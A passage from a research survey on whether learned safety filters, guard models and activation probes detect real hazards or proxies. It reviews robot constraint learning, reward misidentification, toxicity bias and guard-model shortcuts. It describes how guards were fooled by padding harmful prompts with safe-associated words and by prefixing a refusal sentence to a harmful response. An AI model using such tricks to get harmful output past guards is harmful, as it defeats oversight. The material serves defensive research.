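The label I(s) marks the failure set, the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a car touching a wall. A car one metre from the wall and heading towards it at motorway speed is not yet in the failure set, but it is in the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which no action can prevent failure. The tube always contains the failure set and depends on how the system moves. Unlike the critic's score, it doesn't depend on a particular policy, because its definition assumes the best possible control. The standard definition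 also assumes the worst possible disturbances, such as wind.

A filter has to act before failure becomes unavoidable, so the tube is the more useful target. But engineers often can't specify even the failure set, for example when an off-road vehicle has to avoid any terrain that would tip it over. One alternative is inverse constraint learning, where an algorithm infers what is forbidden by observing an expert who never fails. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) examines which of the two sets such an algorithm finds. If the expert drives through a forest, for example, the algorithm could learn where the trees are or where a crash has become unavoidable.

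According to their lemma, an expert looking for the best-performing policy finds the same solutions whether the policy must never enter the failure set F or must never enter the tube BRT(F). A policy that never fails can't enter the tube, because from there it would be bound to fail. Conversely, a policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, because the tube contains F. Safe demonstrations alone therefore can't reveal which set the expert was avoiding.

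Qadri and colleagues then prove that the algorithm recovers the tube. It compares the expert with a learner that pursues the same reward but ignores the constraint. The best possible classifier for telling their states apart gives each state the score

c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. The learner's policy includes enough randomness to visit every state occasionally. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The score is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

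The proof assumes a perfect solver, a known reward, and an expert whose behaviour is random enough to cover the whole safe region. Coverage is the hardest of these to achieve in practice. If a driver always avoids a muddy verge to keep the car clean, the algorithm would give the mud the same infinite score as the approach to a tree. The mud would then be a proxy for danger, learned from the driver's habits. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of many different tasks cover more of the safe region.

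Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One could change its speed and direction about twice as quickly as the other. From demonstrations of about 200 tasks, the algorithm learned regions that resembled the tubes computed from the cars' equations of motion, with some errors where demonstrations were sparse. The less agile car had the larger tube, while the agile car's tube nearly coincided with the obstacle. They suggest that earlier work gave the impression that these algorithms recover the failure set because it often used agile systems.

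### One boundary and three cars

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b is how quickly its brakes slow it. A filter learned on a car with ordinary brakes will start braking 10 m from the wall. The last column shows what happens when cars with different brakes start braking at the same distance.

| Car | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Result of braking at 10 m |
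|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brakes | 5 m/s² | 10 m | Stops just at the wall |
| Strong brakes | 10 m/s² | 5 m | Stops 5 m early |
| Weak brakes | 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | Hits the wall at about 7 m/s |

The wall is the same in all three cases. For the car with ordinary brakes, a crash is unavoidable within 10 m at this speed, so the filter has learned a hazard. But the boundary also reflects the strength of that car's brakes, which can't be determined from its position or speed. The same boundary is too cautious for the car with stronger brakes and unsafe for the car with weaker ones.

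The crash occurs only if the car with weak brakes treats the boundary as the last moment to brake. If engineers train a new policy for that car and forbid it to enter the old region, it has to start braking 20 m from the wall to avoid crossing the boundary before it stops. Qadri and colleagues analyse this kind of transfer and warn of excessive caution rather than crashes. They suggest learning constraints from several systems that move differently and keeping only the region that all of them avoid, which should approximate the failure set. Engineers could then work out a suitable tube for each system.

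### A hot plate and a colour camera

Distance and speed are easy to measure, but other hazards may not appear in the robot's sensor data at all. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, studied this problem with temperature. Their robots used world models, networks that compress camera images into a representation and predict how it will change after each action. A classifier ℓ(z) gives a representation z a negative value if it looks like a failure. A safety filter then learns

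V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ · min{ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)]}.

The minimum records the worst moment along the way, and the maximum selects the best available action a at each step. A negative V therefore means that failure is unavoidable, so this filter's target is the tube itself.

In the simulation, a small vehicle could drive on and off a circular hot plate. It failed if its heat, measured from 0 to 1, rose above 0.8. An infrared camera showed the heat directly, but a colour camera showed damage only after the vehicle had left the plate. The researchers trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 4,000 runs with random actions. The failure labels came from the simulated heat, so they were correct for both models.

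They then placed a cool, stationary vehicle on the plate. With infrared, the filter drove the vehicle off before it overheated, but with colour images alone, the filter kept it there. In the colour-only world model, the vehicle could end up visibly burnt if it left the plate, but not if it stayed. The policy therefore avoided the visible signs of damage, which are a proxy, and let the damage happen.

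To measure how much the images revealed about safety, Kim and colleagues used the share of uncertainty about the label that an observation removes. If Y is the label, X is the observation and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, this share is

I(Y; X) / H(Y) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

They estimated a lower bound on it by training linear probes on the world models' image encoders. The table also gives the probes' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe examples. In the wax task, a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and had to lift the pan before the wax overheated.

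| Task and measure | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, share of uncertainty removed | 0.182 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Vehicle, balanced accuracy | 0.864 | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| Wax, share of uncertainty removed | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Wax, balanced accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |

Kim and colleagues consider the share a better warning sign than balanced accuracy, because a share of 0.22 means that most of the uncertainty remains, while a balanced accuracy of 0.87 might seem good enough for a filter. However, the share only estimates what a linear probe can extract from a single image, and the world models also had a memory of earlier images.

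Even with this memory, the filter trained on colour images lifted the pan in only 3 of its 20 trials. Its world model had predicted failures fairly well on recorded data, with an F1 score, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms, of 0.90 out of 1 when looking 16 steps ahead. But it wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to a failure. This may be because the people operating the arm for the training data tended to lift the pan when the wax was already hot, though the study did not test this. If so, lifting was a proxy of the same kind as a chest drain.

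A third model received only colour images as input but was trained to reconstruct the infrared images as well. A single colour image still removed only 15% of the uncertainty, yet this filter lifted the pan in every trial. A sequence of colour images evidently contained more information about the temperature than the colour-only model had learned to use, which complicates the explanation that the camera couldn't show the hazard. However, the third model's filter lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures, often too early, while the filter with an infrared camera usually acted just before the limit.

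### A block that the planner's representation left out

A hazard can also be visible to the camera but missing from the representation. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. A planner pushed the ball towards a goal, and a filter could replace any proposed action with braking. In every episode, a block stood at a random place in the maze. It was visible in the camera images but did not affect the measurements of the ball's position and speed. An action counted as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

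The study compared three representations. The first was the planner's own, which came from a world model trained without safety labels. The second came from a version of that world model that also learned to predict the labels. The third came from a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels.

To see how well each one separated safe from hazardous actions, Mootz and colleagues grouped recorded actions into cells, so that similar representations and similar actions fell into the same cell. Suppose a cell contains 30 safe actions and one hazardous one. A filter that makes a single decision per cell can refuse the hazardous action only by refusing all 31. The researchers define the overlap as the share of all safe actions that lie in cells with at least one hazardous action. If cell j contains a_j safe and b_j hazardous actions, then

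overlap = (sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells).

No filter of this kind can refuse a smaller share of the safe actions without accepting a hazardous one from the data.

The working filters used trained classifiers instead of cells, with thresholds set on held-out data so that about 2% of hazardous actions would pass. To test directly whether the classifiers responded to the block, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, goal and action. Only the block's position differed, and it made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

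| Representation | Overlap | Scene pairs separated | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 0.96–0.97 | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Planner's, with safety labels in training | 0.94–0.96 | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

These are counterfactual pairs that change only the hazard, and the filter on the planner's representation failed on all of them. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The world model had to predict its own next representation, which it could do without keeping information about the block. The filter met its overall target by accepting only 1.8% of all hazardous actions, but it accepted 15.3% of the block hazards. The overall rate hid this failure, much as the overall AUROC for collapsed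 lungs hid the results for undrained cases.

The separate encoder also made the filter less obstructive. The ball reached as many goals as it did without any filter, while wall contacts fell from 37% to 6% of episodes and block contacts from 11% to 1%. Using finer cells lowered the overlap to 0.37 for the separate encoder and 0.84–0.86 for the planner's representation, but did not change which was higher. The experiment covers only one maze and one world model, and each of the planner's two representations comes from a single training run.

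A new encoder can recover information that another encoder discarded, as Mootz and colleagues note, but not information the sensors never recorded. Sometimes a new encoder is unnecessary because the existing representation already contains the needed information. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that avoids states resembling a picture chosen by the user. For a simulated car, the filter's balanced accuracy was 0.755 when it measured resemblance directly in the world model's representation. Adding a small network, trained on the car's true positions, to extract the relevant features from the same representation raised the accuracy to 0.942.

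### When the hazard is visible but a proxy wins

In the hot-plate and maze experiments, the failing filters had little or no access to the hazard. A robot with full access to the hazard could still rely on a proxy, but this is largely untested for danger predictors. The 600 scene pairs appear to be the only published test of a learned robot safety filter in which only the hazard changes. No published study seems to have changed only a proxy, such as floor colour, and measured the effect on a safety critic or cost predictor. The closest evidence comes from learned rewards and from policies.

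Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied functions that learn what a robot should do from comparisons between pairs of its runs. For runs A and B, the learned reward r gives the probability that B is the better one as

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

For each simulated task, they used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons, and the inputs contained everything needed to reconstruct that reward. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

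| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were nearly always right on comparisons like those in training, but a robot that tried to maximise them behaved poorly. The rewards also scored this poor behaviour higher than the behaviour of successful policies, so the poor results did not come only from failing to find behaviour the rewards favoured.

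In the feeding task, the robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. In most training runs the spoon approached from the front, so moving it further back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward favoured a smaller signed difference between the two positions instead of a smaller distance. This difference is +10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 when it is 10 cm behind. The robot therefore scored best by moving the spoon past the mouth and even behind the head. New comparisons from similar runs seldom included such positions, so they could not expose the mistake.

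The signed difference uses the right features but combines them incorrectly. In the reaching task, the learned reward also used features that were not part of the true reward, such as the speed of the arm's joints, and the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing these features from the input, a simple form of causal feature selection, greatly improved the robot's performance.

A robot that looks for the most rewarding action its safety critic permits will tend to find dangerous actions that the critic has scored as safe. Even with a correct reward, the policy itself can learn a proxy. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

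*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested policies on eight simulated driving and manipulation tasks with correlations of this kind. In one, the amount of traffic was correlated with the time of day. The researchers trained a standard agent for each task and then changed the correlation. On a scale where each agent's reward under its training conditions was 1.00, the agents' rewards fell to between 0.08 and 0.81. The changed tasks were still feasible, since the researchers' own method scored between 0.61 and 1.04 on them. We can't tell from the lower rewards whether the standard agents had misjudged any danger.

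The cleanest test of a proxy alone used a language-model agent, not a robot. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, where a web search was useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where it was not. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a line resembling a web-index reference. They then gave the agent new mathematics problems with and without the cue. On one set of school-level problems, the web-index line raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy barely changed (83.0% with the line and 84.4% without), so checking the answers would not have revealed the habit.

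The agent learned this shortcut only for a tool it had learned to use well. Its accuracy on factual questions rose during training, but it hardly improved at mathematics, and cues suggesting computer code did not increase needless use of its code tool by a comparable amount. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points when the researchers attached the code cues to the factual questions.

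Yang and colleagues also tested an instruction about how to format the answer as a cue, varying the share of training examples with the cue that were factual questions. The shortcut was clear at 80% but had disappeared at 70%, though the exact threshold is uncertain because they did only one training run per condition. Penalising each search that another language model judged unnecessary reduced needless searches to almost zero without lowering accuracy.

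## Do toxicity filters and guard models detect harm or its usual wording?

Text is much easier to edit than a chest X-ray, so researchers can often test a text classifier directly by changing a few words and checking whether its output changes. Deciding on the correct label for the edited text is harder, because changing the words can also change whether the text is harmful.

### Identity terms and dialect

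Early toxicity filters gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced this to the training data of a filter for Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled 127,820 comments as toxic or not, where "toxic" meant rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test data, then nearly 60% of those containing "gay" were toxic, so the word alone predicted the label fairly well.

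The raters need not have made any mistakes for this to happen. The dataset simply had too few ordinary uses of the word. To test this explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless examples from Wikipedia articles that contained the overrepresented identity terms. A control filter got 4,620 random examples from Wikipedia articles instead. They then tested the filters on 77,000 sentences made from templates, which let them put different identity terms into the same sentence. For each term t, they compared the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences that the filter flagged, with the rate for all terms together, and added up the differences:

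Σ |FPR − FPR_t|.

The sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted examples and rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random ones. The AUROC on ordinary comments stayed at about 0.96. The imbalance therefore contributed to the problem, but correcting it left much of the unevenness in place.

In other datasets, the problem was in the labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. It used an existing model to estimate the probability that each tweet was in the African American English dialect. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35).

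Classifiers trained on the two collections produced far more false positives for tweets in African American English than for those in white-aligned English. Among tweets that annotators had not considered offensive, the first classifier called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second classifier's equivalent rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The first classifier was still more accurate on African American English (94.3% compared with 87.5%), presumably because annotators had called most of those tweets offensive.

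Sap and colleagues also studied how people produce such labels by asking three groups of crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group received no extra information, another saw each tweet's estimated dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. When rating tweets in African American English, workers in the first group judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if part of the difference comes from readers misjudging an unfamiliar dialect, a filter that matched the original labels perfectly would repeat their mistakes, and testing it against the same labels would not reveal them.

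### Harmless requests with alarming words

Chat models can make similar mistakes when deciding whether to answer a question. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to gut a fish or how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 harmful questions made by slightly editing them. Because the suspicious wording stays largely the same while the hazard changes, comparing a model's responses to the two sets can help show whether it is reacting to the hazard or to a word like "kill".

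Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6% in part. In some partial refusals, the model objected to a figure of speech and then answered the question correctly. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning the model is too sensitive to particular words or phrases.

That explanation is incomplete, because the 38% applies to Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Without those instructions, the model refused only 14% outright. With them, it refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe contexts such as video games, although it mostly identified the context as safe. Refusal is therefore an imperfect sign of what a chat model has detected, since the model may represent harm and refusal separately. Interpreting the results also requires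 the harmful questions, because Mistral's 7B model refused fewer than 1% of the harmless questions outright but complied with even the most unsafe ones.

### Keywords in guard models

A guard model's output is the verdict itself, which makes its mistakes easier to interpret. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words that such guards might use as shortcuts. They ranked the words in the training prompts by local mutual information. For a word w and a label y, this is

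LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y)).

The logarithm is positive when the word makes the label more likely, and the first factor gives more weight to common words. In the training data of WildGuard, an open guard model, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Much of the data is synthetic, and its safe prompts are typically questions while its harmful ones tend to be commands.

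To test whether guards rely on these words, the researchers added up to 100 safe-associated words to the end of 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard wrongly accepted 20 of the prompts, and another guard, NemoGuard, accepted 135. Judging by their detection rates on the unedited benchmark, they would have accepted about 5 and 40 without the added words. This is strong evidence that NemoGuard relies on these words, but WildGuard kept nearly all its verdicts even with up to 100 misleading words attached. In a second test, both guards flagged prompts made entirely of harmful-associated words more often than prompts made of random words. This is weaker evidence, because a string of alarming words has no clear meaning and it isn't obvious that a guard should accept it.

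Tasawong and colleagues also compared the wording of six benchmarks with that of WildGuard's training data. In the table, precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Prompts | Safe-associated words in safe prompts | Harmful-associated words in safe prompts | WildGuard's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% |
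| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% |

Precision was highest on XSTest, where the safe prompts used words in about the same proportions as in training. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the lower precision on the other benchmarks to the shift in keywords. The results on those benchmarks fit this explanation less well. JailbreakBench differs most from the training data, but precision was higher on it than on three of the others. Precision also depends on what share of a benchmark's prompts are harmful, just as the share of correct pneumonia alarms depended on how common pneumonia was.

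XSTest also provides evidence that WildGuard doesn't rely on keywords alone. The harmful prompts in XSTest contain 36.2% safe-associated words and 13.5% harmful-associated ones, so they look like WildGuard's safe training prompts. WildGuard still caught 91.5% of them.

The researchers then tried to remove the keywords' influence without retraining the guard. Shuffling the words of a prompt X destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords, so they subtracted part of the score for the shuffled version:

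f_new(X) = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X).

Here f is the guard's raw score, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt. At full strength, correcting for harmful-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%.

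The keywords had contributed to correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, and removing them did not make the guard better at using the rest of the prompt. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that training must also strengthen the features the guard is supposed to use.

### When a refusal counts as proof of safety

Guards also check chat models' responses, which can contain a different cue. Developers often build the training data for this task by taking harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without it. Feng, Zang and colleagues counted the results in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard (*When Refusal Looks Safe*, 2026).

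| Response to a harmful prompt | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 10,651 | 0 |
| Complies | 2,294 | 8,341 |

In the training data of GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". Training on either dataset therefore gives a guard few or no examples of harmful responses that contain a refusal, such as one that declines in one sentence and gives dangerous instructions in the next.

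Feng and colleagues tested nine guards on such responses. They took harmful responses from a test set and inserted a short refusal into each, leaving everything else unchanged. They counted a failure when a guard flagged the original response but cleared the edited one. They tried three refusal sentences and, as a control, three sentences that did not refuse anything, including an irrelevant fact. The table shows the share of all 282 harmful responses for which at least one of the three sentences caused a failure when placed at the start.

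| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GuardReasoner's | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GuardReasoner's | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
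| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had flagged only 67.4% of the original responses, so the added sentences reversed more than half of its correct detections. Only the proxy changes within each counterfactual pair, and the control sentences rule out the possibility that any added text confuses the guard. The effect also grew as the inserted sentence expressed a refusal more completely. For WildGuard, it rose from 4.6% for a fragment to 21.4% for the full sentence, while a fragment without the refusal had no effect.

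The last two guards in the table learned from data with more varied safe responses. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic ones that offer other help, explain the possible harm or redirect the conversation, as well as some that only refuse. The ranking of the guards is consistent with the training data creating the shortcut, but the guards also differ in size and base model. A better test would train the same guard on each kind of data separately, like the experiments that varied how unevenly the pneumonia cases were split between two hospitals. Varied safe responses also don't protect a guard from other shortcuts. Safe-associated keywords often misled NemoGuard, which comes from the same project as Aegis2.

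Many of the wrong verdicts occurred even though the guard still classified the edited response as complying with the request rather than refusing it. Feng and colleagues could check this because five of the guards also classify whether a response is a refusal. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard's verdict to harmless, its refusal label also changed 61.6% of the time. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was 18.6%.

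### Switching off the shortcut

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut from seven of the guards without retraining them, leaving out the two based on Aegis2. Their method decides which internal components to keep, choosing among attention heads, which carry information between words, and individual neurons. The kept components must reproduce the guard's original verdicts on ordinary examples, while the discarded ones must reproduce its shortcut-driven mistakes. For a set of kept components M and its complement 1 − M, the training objective is

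L = λ₁ · L_correct(M) + λ₂ · L_shortcut(1 − M) + γ · L_size.

The last term penalises discarding too much. For most guards, the researchers used 300 examples of the shortcut and 150 ordinary responses, then permanently switched off the discarded components, which were 0.7% to 8.6% of the total.

After the repair, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and WildGuard's fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The repair used only examples with the refusal at the start, but it also reduced the average failure rate for refusals in the middle or at the end. On BeaverTails, a dataset the repair did not use, the average failure rate for refusals at the start fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. The two GuardReasoner models improved least.

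Normal performance changed little on average. The F1 score went from 75.3% to 75.0% for harmful responses and from 87.1% to 86.6% for recognising refusals. But most of the guards also became more likely to call a response harmful. The smaller Llama Guard 3 caught 77.3% of harmful responses after the repair, up from 64.2%, while its F1 score fell slightly, which implies that its precision dropped from about 70% to 56%. Some of the reduction in failures may therefore come from the guards calling more responses harmful in general, rather than from reading them more accurately.

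Discarding only neurons eliminated WildGuard's failures at the start of a response but cut its F1 score from 75.9% to 41.6%. Discarding only attention heads preserved the F1 score but left the failure rate at 16.0%.

### Finding cues that nobody suspected

All of these studies began with a suspicion about a particular kind of cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such cues. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so the researchers can check it against the whole dataset. A pattern remains a candidate if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

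An association in the data doesn't show that a classifier uses the pattern. UNMASK therefore looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier gives them the associated label unusually often. If so, one language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label is still the same. The measure of reliance is

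Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text),

where p(y) is the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers this probability by a large enough and statistically significant amount on average.

On CivilComments, a large collection of online comments with toxicity labels, UNMASK found ten patterns. Six contained identity terms, the same kind of proxy that Dixon and colleagues had found. BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained as toxicity classifiers, exploited all ten. One of the ten, derogatory language, is not clearly a proxy, because it is often what makes a comment toxic.

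Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to build balanced groups of comments and retrained only BERT's last layer on them. Accuracy in the worst of the 16 groups, defined by label and identity, rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. BERT's earlier layers evidently already contained information for better classification that the original last layer had not used well.

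In film reviews, UNMASK found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels. Removing them while preserving the opinion barely changed BERT's predictions, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as exploited. A search for associations without this editing step would have reported all 13 as shortcuts.

UNMASK only finds cues that simple code can detect, so it may miss cues such as tone or topic. A rewrite may also change more than its target, and the method often removes several patterns at once. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

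The search also works on data alone, without a classifier to test. In the safety part of RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, an apologetic refusal was the cue most strongly associated with the preference label. The odds of that label were 161 times as high with the cue as without it.

### Guards that read a written policy

A guard that is given a definition of what is forbidden might depend less on the usual wording of harmful text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two such guards. They take a written policy along with the text to be judged, reason about how the policy applies, and then label the text. An operator can change the rules without retraining the guard.

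In OpenAI's internal test, each text came with several policies, and a guard got credit only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. The larger guard succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. These scores don't show how closely the guards follow the policies, because a guard relying on a general notion of harm could often give the right answer without using the policy.

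In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this directly on other models. They took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe while the text stayed the same. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, gave the correct new verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, did so in 36%. This test favours models that rarely flag anything, and Qwen3-4B without reasoning was poor at catching violations. But DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the rules were reordered, which should make no difference, so its training to follow policies had not made it apply them reliably.

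Policies also become harder to apply when their rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations, each with policies at three levels of difficulty. The model had to name exactly the rules the conversation broke, usually five to seven out of 16 to 33. The second level added exceptions and conditions, and the third also rewrote the policy in invented terms, so familiar ideas about harm helped little.

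| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

The OpenAI guard did much better at the second level when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already selected, so most of its trouble there came from the difficulty of processing many rules together rather than from reliance on proxies. For individual rules, however, Zhang and colleagues found that a common cause of error was matching words in the conversation to words in the rule. GPT-5.5, for instance, could hold a chatbot responsible for a statement that the chatbot had only quoted or had denied. Giving a model the policy to read can thus create new proxies, because the model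 may treat the policy's own words as keywords.

Some developers now train guards on the same content under different policies, so that the content alone can't determine the label. *SingGuard* (2026) describes this approach for a guard that handles text and images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to images and reports that matched pairs, one allowed and one blocked, were essential for stable results. Adding written policies to the training data seems less effective by itself. In a *UniGuard* (2026) experiment, it raised the score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with similar policies, but only slightly improved scores on two others.

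### Guards that reason before deciding

Training a guard to reason before its verdict, which might also help it look past the wording, made almost no difference to benchmark scores in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026). Earlier comparisons of guards with and without reasoning usually involved different models or data, but this study trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model both ways on the same 127,465 examples. Over three training runs each, the version that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict averaged an F1 score of 81.35 on public benchmarks, and the version that gave only the verdict averaged 81.42.

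Na suggests that the guard's reasoning mostly justifies a verdict it has already reached. Resampling the reasoning several times and taking the majority verdict changed the result for only 5.1% of inputs. That alone is weak evidence, since useful reasoning could also lead to the same verdict every time. But a linear probe that used the guard's activations to estimate whether an input was harmful was also about as confident early in the reasoning as at the end.

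Reasoning guards may also be harder to tune. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless inputs, a reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful inputs, while a smaller classifier without reasoning caught 44.8%. The reasoning guard's scores tended to be close to either 0 or 1, which left little room for a stricter threshold. The two guards also had different architectures, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

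The result applies to small guards that have learned to imitate written reasoning, and to benchmarks where a single judgement is usually enough. Na expects reasoning to be more useful for policies that take several steps to apply. The results of Zhang and colleagues support this. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting made little difference for independent rules, but improved its score by 5.5 points for rules with exceptions and by 14.5 points for policies in invented terms. (This score gave credit for nearly correct answers.)

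Benchmark scores can't show whether reasoning protects a guard against shortcuts, but three of the guards Feng and colleagues tested write out their reasoning. Added refusals misled the two GuardReasoner models far more often than the Nemotron reasoning guard, which had more varied training data. Nemotron Safety Guard, which was trained on Aegis2 without written reasoning, did almost as well as the Nemotron reasoning guard.

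## Do probes on a language model's activations detect harm or the source of the text?

A harm probe takes far less compute to run than a guard model, which has to process the whole text itself, because the probe uses activations that the chat model has already computed. To build one, a developer collects prompts labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the frozen chat model, and saves the activations from one layer. The simplest probes keep only the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), because by then the model can combine information from the whole prompt. A linear probe then learns to separate the two kinds of prompt, and flags a new prompt when its score is above a threshold.

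Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of running the service. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as that check. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model it was protecting. Developers also hope that a probe can use the chat model's understanding of the text, and so depend less on wording than a small separate classifier would.

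### Familiar prompts and new ones

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this hope on seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe learned to separate one dataset of harmful prompts from one dataset of ordinary prompts, and was over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets.

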